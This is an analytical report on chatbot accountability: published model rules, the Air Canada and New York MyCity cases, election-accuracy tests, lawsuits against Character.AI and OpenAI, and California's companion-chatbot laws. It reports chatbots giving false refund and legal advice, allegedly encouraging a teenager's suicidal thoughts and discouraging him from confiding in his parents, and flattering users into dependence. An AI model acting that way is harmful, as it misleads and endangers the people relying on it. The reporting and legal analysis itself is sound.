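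States may still be able to sue Meta over its chatbots. The settlement preserves claims from investigations that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, listed in a letter the day before. PPC Land notes that the letter is not attached to the judgment, so outsiders cannot see whether the list includes chatbots. Weiser called chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement, according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Torrez was already preparing to sue an AI company over a chatbot that he said children had become emotionally attached to.

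### What outsiders can check when the rules are public

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution serve the same purpose as Meta's standards but are more general. Since December 2025 the Model Spec has included principles for users under 18, which rule out immersive romantic role play with teenagers. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, and under its constitution Claude should use sensible judgement if it seems to be talking to a minor anyway. OpenAI's rule is easier to test, because a tester can pose as a teenager and ask for a romantic role play, whereas reasonable people might disagree about whether Claude had used sensible judgement.

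Most obviously, publishing the rules lets outsiders object to a bad one before it does much damage. If Meta had published the rule that allowed romantic conversations with children, that rule would probably not have lasted a day. Outsiders can also compare successive versions of the rules. Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept its standards confidential but found this frustrating, because such documents are among the best available descriptions of how a chatbot can be expected to behave.

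Researchers can also test whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took more than 100 statements from these guidelines and generated questions to test each one. They tested 16 models from six developers, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. This is a lenient standard, since a judge from the same company may share the blind spots of the model it is judging.

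Some failures come from the specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' answers diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases. Where OpenAI's models disagreed with one another, they were much more likely to break the Model Spec. The most likely explanation is that the Spec is ambiguous or contradictory on those points, which a company can fix by rewriting the text.

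Both teams used artificial questions, so neither result shows how often violations occur in ordinary conversations. Readers of a published specification also cannot see the detailed instructions that raters receive, so a company could publish admirable principles and still give its contractors a manual like Meta's.

Company reports on real use may not fill this gap. Meta publishes figures on how often content breaks its community standards. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in New Mexico, testified that these figures reflect Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that the reports did not adequately inform the public of the risks to young users.

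### Reasons to keep some rules confidential

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Neumann and colleagues list three reasons given for keeping system prompts secret: protecting proprietary information, making the model harder to manipulate, and keeping safety rules effective. The last applies strongly to a rulebook full of borderline examples. Meta's standards specified which violent images users could and could not have, and someone who knows the exact limits can word a request to fall just within them.

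Raters also need explicit examples of terrible answers, because each rater will interpret a vague rule differently. Such examples look shocking in a newspaper even when the rule is sound. If companies had to publish everything, they might write vaguer rules or give the difficult instructions orally, and then even a court would have trouble finding out what raters had been told.

These arguments support withholding the detailed examples, but not the basic rule on whether a chatbot may flirt with a child, since a would-be abuser learns nothing useful from a published ban. They also don't justify keeping the full rulebook from a regulator, who could read the examples in confidence if given the approval role that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Only Meta's own staff approved its standards, and the first outsiders known to have challenged them were reporters with a leaked copy.

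## Air Canada, New York City and who answers for a deployer's chatbot

OpenAI and Meta trained the models behind their own chatbots, but most organisations with a chatbot on their website deploy a model that someone else trained. In early 2024, two of these deployers had to defend bad advice from their chatbots, Air Canada before a small-claims tribunal and New York City in the press.

### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot offered

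Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer was wrong, and it linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied for the refund on 17 November.

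The following February, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. A representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon instead. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small disputes quickly and informally. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from written evidence, without a hearing.

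Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The airline may not have put the argument as bluntly as he did. He wrote that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chat.

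Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had not used the term. A claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and its representative had conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading. Its main defence against the charge of carelessness was that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. For the same reason, he found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot.

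The loss was the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. An Air Canada agent had quoted about $380 each way by telephone, and since the airline produced no other figure, Rivers used that one and added taxes and charges. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips in the ruling's addition made the damages $20 too low.)

### What the ruling leaves open

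The decision did not come from a court, as Business Law Today points out, so no court has to follow it. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, describes it as a modest step from earlier law on companies' liability for automated tools that they had programmed in advance.

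Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the error could have come from a script that somebody at the airline wrote. People often cite Moffatt v. Air Canada as a ruling on generative AI, but it may not be one.

The difference matters for the test of reasonable care. A company cannot read a language model's answers in advance, as it can a script, so it has to test a sample and decide how many errors it will accept. Rivers did not have to decide how much testing is enough, because Air Canada apparently offered no evidence of any. The claim he upheld requires carelessness, although his remark that a company is responsible for all the information on its website sounds like liability without fault. A deployer with good test records might therefore win a similar case.

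Air Canada also said that its contract terms protected it, but it did not supply the relevant part. A company that supplied its terms might do better.

The tribunal can order a party to do something or stop doing it, but here it ordered only a payment, 15 months after the chatbot gave its answer. The ruling did not require Air Canada to correct the chatbot or to let anyone check that it had.

### New York City keeps its chatbot running

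New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. Reporters tested it in March 2024. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), published with the newsroom THE CITY, the chatbot told them that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, neither of which is legal in the city. It also told them that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare circumstances.

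Days later Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems but kept the chatbot online. He said his staff would fix it and that it needed real-world experience to improve. The city's inspectors know the rules, and it could have gained much of that experience by having them question the chatbot before business owners did. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

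The city changed the page's warnings first, calling the chatbot "a beta product" and telling visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could give professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take.

In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who faced a $12 billion budget gap, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first story.

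The city also had an official watchdog, the Comptroller, whose *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found the whole MyCity programme, which had cost $100 million, poorly managed. But that criticism concerned project management and contracts, and favourable findings on both would not have stopped the chatbot from misstating the law.

### Comparing a lawsuit with bad publicity

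Shortly before the reporters published their tests, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada case at a public panel. "That can't happen to government," he said, arguing that a government cannot risk losing people's trust even once. It did happen to the city, which kept the chatbot running for almost two more years.

Moffatt could compel Air Canada to reply and pay, which reporters cannot do. But the claim depended on a customer who noticed the error, kept a screenshot and pursued about $880 for more than a year. Many people would have given up, and the company would have kept their money. Reporters could test New York City's chatbot on any rule without waiting for anyone to lose money. They tested it again after the city changed the page and found that it still gave false answers, but nobody retested Air Canada's chatbot in Moffatt's case.

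A claim like Moffatt's would also have been harder to win against New York. The claimant's reliance must be reasonable, and the city could have pointed to its notice telling people not to rely on the chatbot. That notice may well have protected the city from lawsuits, though it did little to make the answers safer. The people with the most to lose were often not users. A waiter whose employer kept the tips could sue the employer, but could hardly claim to have relied on the city's advice if he or she had never asked the chatbot anything.

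That left voters and the press to correct the chatbot. Elections are an imprecise way to do this, because voters choose a mayor only every four years and for many reasons. The press supplied the evidence, but the new mayor removed the chatbot when he was looking for savings, so a cheaper one with the same faults might have lasted longer.

### What the developer controls and what it leaves to the deployer

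New York's chatbot involved at least three organisations. Microsoft supplied the AI service, a consultancy called Nuvalence worked with the city on the tool, and the city decided when to launch it, what to warn people about and whether to keep it. Bovens calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands. But the city could shut the chatbot down without Microsoft's agreement, which is a good reason to hold the deployer responsible first.

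A developer and a deployer can settle by contract which of them pays if a customer sues. The customer has not signed that contract and can normally still sue the deployer, while some injured users have begun to sue developers directly under product-liability law. In their documents, developers tend to push responsibility towards the deployer. In the guide it issued with Llama 2, Meta told companies building on the model that they "are responsible for assessing risks" of their applications.

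A usage policy sets out what a developer's customers may not do with its model. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists bans on deceptive political campaigns, voter fraud and spreading misleading information about voting. Anthropic has said it enforces its election rules by auditing how customers use its developer interface and by working with Amazon and Google, whose cloud services also offer its models. These rules mostly target deliberate deception. They apply less clearly to a deployer whose carelessness leads its chatbot to give the wrong registration deadline, and a voter who misses the deadline as a result has no say in whether Anthropic acts.

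Another company's software sends messages to a model and receives its answers through the developer interface, or API. A deployer that uses a model this way gets only some of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints evenly, and that training carries over to a deployer's product. In its own Claude app, Anthropic also instructs Claude to do this in the system prompt, and it shows a banner directing people who ask about voter registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide. A deployer has to recreate both the instruction and the banner in its own product.

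Web search is especially important for election questions, because a model's training stops at a fixed date and election rules keep changing. It helps only if the product has it switched on. OpenAI made a similar product-level addition before the 2026 midterms, when it built data on deadlines and voting locations from the non-profit Democracy Works into ChatGPT, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). A company that uses an OpenAI model in its own chatbot would presumably have to get such data itself.

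### Tests of election answers in 2026

During the 2026 campaign, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services common voter questions, using wording from Google's search suggestions. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

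Scores like these do not capture every safeguard. A banner puts a link to TurboVote beside an answer but does not correct it. A tester who scores only the text could find the same error in Claude's own app and in a product that another company built on Claude, although a voter using the app would be more likely to find the right date. To measure how much the app's other safeguards matter, someone would have to ask the app and the developer interface the same questions at the same time and compare the answers.

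Anthropic's published tests do not show how often Claude gets voting rules wrong. In April 2026 the company reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8% of 600 election prompts, half of them harmful requests it should refuse and half legitimate ones it should help with. Anthropic also found that Claude searched the web 95% of the time when asked about the midterms, but a model can pass both tests and still misread the page it finds.

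The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, checked the same model's accuracy in June. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, rated 64% of the model's English answers to ordinary voting questions accurate and complete, against 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They counted an answer as a failure if it left out a step a voter needed, a stricter standard than Gardner's. They chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the scores are probably lower than they would be nationally.

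The researchers tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, with web search on, and acknowledged that voters might see different answers in the consumer products. They had to question the sixth, Meta's chatbot, by hand in its public version, and it scored lowest, at 61%. The different method makes the comparison rough, but the result gives little support to the idea that public versions are reliably more accurate. All six models did worse in Spanish, so a deployer with Spanish-speaking customers cannot rely on tests in English.

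Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a January 2024 test in which more than 40 election officials and other experts rated 130 responses from five models and found about half of the answers inaccurate. The testers used developer interfaces. A Meta spokesman said this made the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use the Meta AI assistant, not the underlying model. The testers replied that many apps and websites run on these interfaces, so voters may use the underlying models without knowing it.

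The testers had the stronger argument. Meta's objection is fair when judging how well Meta AI answers voters, but the test without Meta's safeguards may be more realistic for everyone using another company's product.

Developers also publish less about those users. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app concerned elections and voting during one week before the vote. On Election Day the share exceeded 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Neither figure includes conversations with chatbots that other companies built on Claude. In 2024 Anthropic told Proof News that its voting pop-up did not appear through the developer interface and that it was exploring how to add something similar there. In its April 2026 update, Anthropic still described the banner only as a feature of its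 own app.

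## Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

The families suing Character.AI and OpenAI say that chatbots helped to cause deaths. That is much harder to prove than Jake Moffatt's claim that a wrong answer cost him a few hundred dollars, because anyone could check that answer. During 2026 a Canadian province and at least nine US states also sued OpenAI. Most of the plaintiffs' claims are still unproven. In the cases described here, judges have ruled on whether claims may go ahead, which court should hear them and who may see the evidence, but not on whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

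### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI, an app run by Character Technologies, lets people talk with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III of Florida started using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he fell in love with a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*, and that his mental health declined severely. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued in federal court that October. She alleged that the company had designed the app to manipulate users, with chatbots that posed as real people and as lovers, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

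Her lawyers relied mainly on product liability and negligence. In a product-liability claim, the plaintiff tries to show that the product's design, or the lack of a warning, made it unreasonably dangerous. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the maker was careless. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to meet it. Under both theories, the plaintiff must also prove that the defect or the carelessness caused the harm.

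### The May 2025 ruling on speech and products

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim, so she made no finding about what had happened to Setzer.

Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, ruled out the suit. The company seems to have relied on its users' right to receive speech instead of its own right to publish, as the law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments*, therefore described the company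 as having lost the point "at least for now". The company could have raised the argument again later, with evidence.

Goldman thought the judge was plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. The free-speech group FIRE backed an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), and argues on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The critics are probably right on the narrow point that a chatbot's output is speech, since it is hard to explain why a sentence would stop being speech because a model produced it. But this would not automatically protect the company, because courts also punish fraud and false advertising, which consist of words.

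On product liability, Conway treated Character.AI as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of possible defects included the lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. Goldman called this distinction nonsensical, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He added that the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring age checks online. The Supreme Court greatly weakened that second objection in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages.

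The line between design and content works reasonably well for a missing age check, which a company can add without changing the chatbot's answers, but badly for sycophancy. When a chatbot agrees with a despairing teenager, the design fault consists entirely of what the chatbot says.

Conway also found that the company could owe users a duty of care, because it had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. She dismissed the claim that it had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, finding that its conduct was not outrageous enough.

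Google also had to stay in the case. Character.AI's technology began at Google, which later licensed it and rehired key engineers. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, much as the supplier of a faulty part can be liable for the finished machine. Goldman worried that this reasoning might make any developer strictly liable for whatever another company builds on its model, and that developers might stop letting others build on their models. The same reasoning would give injured users a way around contracts that shift responsibility from developers to deployers.

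Garcia also accused Google of aiding Character Technologies. In 2021 Google had decided not to release the chatbot after employees warned that users might read too much meaning into its words. Conway thought one could infer from this that Google knew the product was defective. Google had not yet had a chance to give evidence of any later fixes.

### The settlement and the ban on minors

Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal the ruling immediately. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court ruled on the speech question. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

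By then the company had already made its biggest change. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and the ban took effect in late November, 21 months after Setzer's death. No court had ordered the ban, but the company was under pressure from Garcia's suit, suits by other families, and the Federal Trade Commission's demand for information in September. Also that September, Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee and accused such companies of using their chatbots' memory to build "a psychiatric profile of our kids."

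The ban can only work if the company recognises minors, and a teenager who has become attached to a character has a strong reason to pose as an adult. Someone could test Character.AI the way the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's age prediction. Without such a test, parents have little more than the company's announcement to rely on.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims, including strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them.

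Their allegations about monitoring matter most for internal governance. They say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. They also allege that OpenAI could block a conversation automatically. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that the company did this for requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do it for self-harm.

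If the Raines prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it lacked the means to intervene. They would still have to address the possibility that a flag was recorded in a database without any employee knowing about it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching conversations for self-harm in March 2025, the month before Adam died. That could help OpenAI argue that no employee knew, but it could also help the Raines argue that the company was careless not to look.

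In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it. It also blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, whose terms of use forbid users to bypass its safeguards and require those under 18 to have a parent's permission. This last defence is the least convincing, because OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT but did not start estimating users' ages until the following January.

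For most of the next year, no trial date was set. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated Raine and about a dozen similar cases in a single proceeding so that they could share evidence and legal rulings. He also paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). At a hearing in July, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that the roughly two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years.

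### Florida's suit and the fight over where to hear it

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. A state can sue without waiting for a particular family to come forward, and it can ask a court to protect everyone within its borders. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Altman personally of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither. It also alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and an order against collecting personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

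Much of the evidence in Florida's complaint is second-hand. Its account of Adam Raine's death comes from his parents' complaint, and part of its account of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University comes from a suit by a victim's widow. Repeating these accounts does not add evidence for them. Some of the studies the complaint cites tested chatbots from companies other than OpenAI. The complaint also states that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, although OpenAI had been predicting users' ages for months. Florida's argument may be stronger for people who use ChatGPT without an account, a group the complaint discusses separately.

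OpenAI first responded to Florida's lawsuit by moving it to federal court in July. It argued that the case raised questions of federal law because Florida relied partly on the federal rules for children's data. Florida called the argument "frivolous" and an attempt to cause delay, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

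### British Columbia and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and wounded 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over worrying conversations, but the shooter opened a second one. In September, the province sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that the company's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy," the province's lawyers wrote.

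OpenAI argued in September that Canadian courts should hear the Tumbler Ridge cases because most of the witnesses and records are in British Columbia. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, replied that OpenAI's decision not to report was made in the United States. In December the company asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI contrasted itself with a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The company also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

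American law does not normally make one person responsible for preventing another's crime. Psychotherapists are an exception because of their special relationship with their patients. The plaintiffs need the court to recognise a similar relationship here. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) writes that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

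If companies had to report every conversation that looked dangerous, false alarms would overwhelm the police. But British Columbia alleges that people had already reviewed the account and judged the threat serious enough to report. A duty limited to such cases would produce far fewer reports. It might also give companies a reason to review less, unless they also had a duty to review accounts.

The case over the Florida State University shooting involves a weaker version of the claim. OpenAI says there that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company would find it much harder to argue that it knew nothing in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff had banned the account.

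### Eight states sue on the same day

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They used the same outside lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by assuring them that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse the company of designing a flattering chatbot to make people dependent on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

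OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said that ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over and that minors need a parent's permission. It responded to the charge of dependence by saying that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures don't answer the charge, because the states are worried about the teenagers who use ChatGPT most, and the average can stay low even if a small group talks to it for hours every night.

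A deception claim is easier to prove than a wrongful-death claim because a state can compare what OpenAI promised with what ChatGPT did, without having to prove that a conversation caused a death. But a company can cure a deception by changing its advertisements, so the orders the states seek matter more than the penalties. The states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure their safety, which goes far beyond what a consumer protection judge usually supervises.

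### What lawsuits have brought out

OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the shooter's conversations. In December 2026 a federal judge rejected the company's attempt to keep them confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The conversations will let outsiders test OpenAI's defence. To judge the 1,800 refusals, a reader also needs to know how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered.

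Lawsuits often end before the public learns this much. A trial is expensive and brings bad publicity, and a loss on appeal could set a rule for the whole industry, so a company has strong reasons to settle with a sympathetic family. OpenAI had another reason in 2026. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* pointed out that it would have to disclose the legal risk to investors. The family also has good reason to accept, since it receives money and avoids years in court. But if the terms are private, outsiders cannot tell whether the company agreed to change anything, let alone check whether it did.

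Settlements with states can be better in this respect. Meta's agreement with the attorneys general in August 2026 had public terms and an independent auditor, though it did not cover chatbots. The states' lawyers may still care more about the money. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring a private firm for the OpenAI investigation on a contingent fee, which is normally paid from whatever the state recovers. This lets a small state take on a very rich company, but it also gives the firm more reason to hold out for a large payment than for an audit.

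### Proving the cause and setting a rule

Causation will be the hardest part of the death cases. OpenAI's estimate implies that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them will die whatever ChatGPT tells them, so a death after a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. But statistics cannot settle an individual case in OpenAI's favour, because a jury can read the whole exchange and may conclude that a particular answer caused the death, especially if the person wanted to seek help and the chatbot advised against it.

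Different courts may also reach different conclusions about the same conversations. In a California state case, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother. In a federal case, the lawyers for his estate say that it contributed to his suicide. OpenAI failed to have the federal case halted in April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026), so two courts will examine his use of ChatGPT separately. Nine state courts will also separately examine the claims by Florida and the eight other states.

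A trial court's decision binds only the parties to the case. Other courts have to follow a rule only once an appeal court above them has set it, and each state's highest court has the final say on that state's negligence and product liability law. Until then, a developer can settle after a ruling that its app is partly a product, as Character Technologies did, and its competitors can continue as before. Responding to the eight states, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Legislatures can pass industry-wide rules without waiting for an appeal.

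## California's chatbot laws, from disclosure to independent audit

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots, which apply to every company they cover regardless of how the families' lawsuits end. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires companies to disclose information to users and the state. Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after Adam Raine, requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot and then submit to an independent audit, a requirement legislators had cut from SB 243 a year earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, but most of its duties start in July 2027. No audits have been done under it yet, and the first are due by January 2029.

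### What SB 243 requires

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT probably fits that description as well as Character.AI does, even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. The law excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple smart speakers. Its duties fall on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to Californians.

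The operator must say clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. This disclosure addresses deception, but a person can know that a chatbot is software and still become attached to it.

The operator also may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a helpline. It must publish details of the protocol on its website, so outsiders can compare them with what the chatbot does, as testers have done with OpenAI's parental alerts.

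When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. The operator must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

From July 2027, operators must report once a year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must describe their protocols and state how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That count will be hard to interpret, since it could rise because more users are in distress, because the chatbot has more users, or because the company has made its detector more sensitive and sends more people a helpline number by mistake.

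Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for an order to change the product, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 minimum makes it worthwhile to sue over small injuries, which it often isn't under ordinary law. Jake Moffatt spent over a year on a claim against Air Canada worth less than that. However, a user can't sue over a missing notice alone. *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis of the bill, explained that the user must have suffered concrete harm, such as a mental health episode after the chatbot failed to refer them to a crisis service.

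### How the audits disappeared in 2025

The July 2025 version of the bill was considerably stronger. According to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary, it would have required operators to undergo regular independent audits and post a summary of the results online, free to the public. It would also have required them to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which encourages compulsive use, and to remind all users, including adults, that the chatbot was not human.

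The annual reports would also have included a more useful number, how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The public could have learned something about the chatbot's faults from that number, whereas the number of referrals mostly shows how often a safeguard came on. There was a good reason to narrow the reports. A federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated controversial speech, and the committee warned that SB 243's reports might face the same objection.

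Amendments on 4 September removed the audits, though no such constitutional problem explains the change. The Assembly passed the bill six days later by 59 votes to 1. According to a Senate floor analysis, the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill's requirements and eliminate third-party auditing. An Assembly analysis described the audits as replaced with self-reporting, a change that the Legislature acknowledged had cost the bill some support. That description is generous, because the July version had already required annual reports.

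TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, told legislators in 2026 that they had removed the audits after the industry showed how burdensome audits would be and how much confidential information they might expose.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had opposed the bill, came to support it (CalMatters, 2025), while Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight withdrew their support. In *SB 243*, a letter to the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, Tech Oversight's California director Haworth (2025) objected to the loss of the audits, the new exemptions and the long wait for reports. She also criticised the rule that protected only users the operator knew were minors, because a company can avoid learning users' ages. ChatGPT, for example, had no age prediction until January 2026.

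### The route to a second law

Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight had moved their support to AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or sexual interactions. Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it might lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors. His concern was reasonable, since nobody can show that a language model is incapable of a bad answer. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

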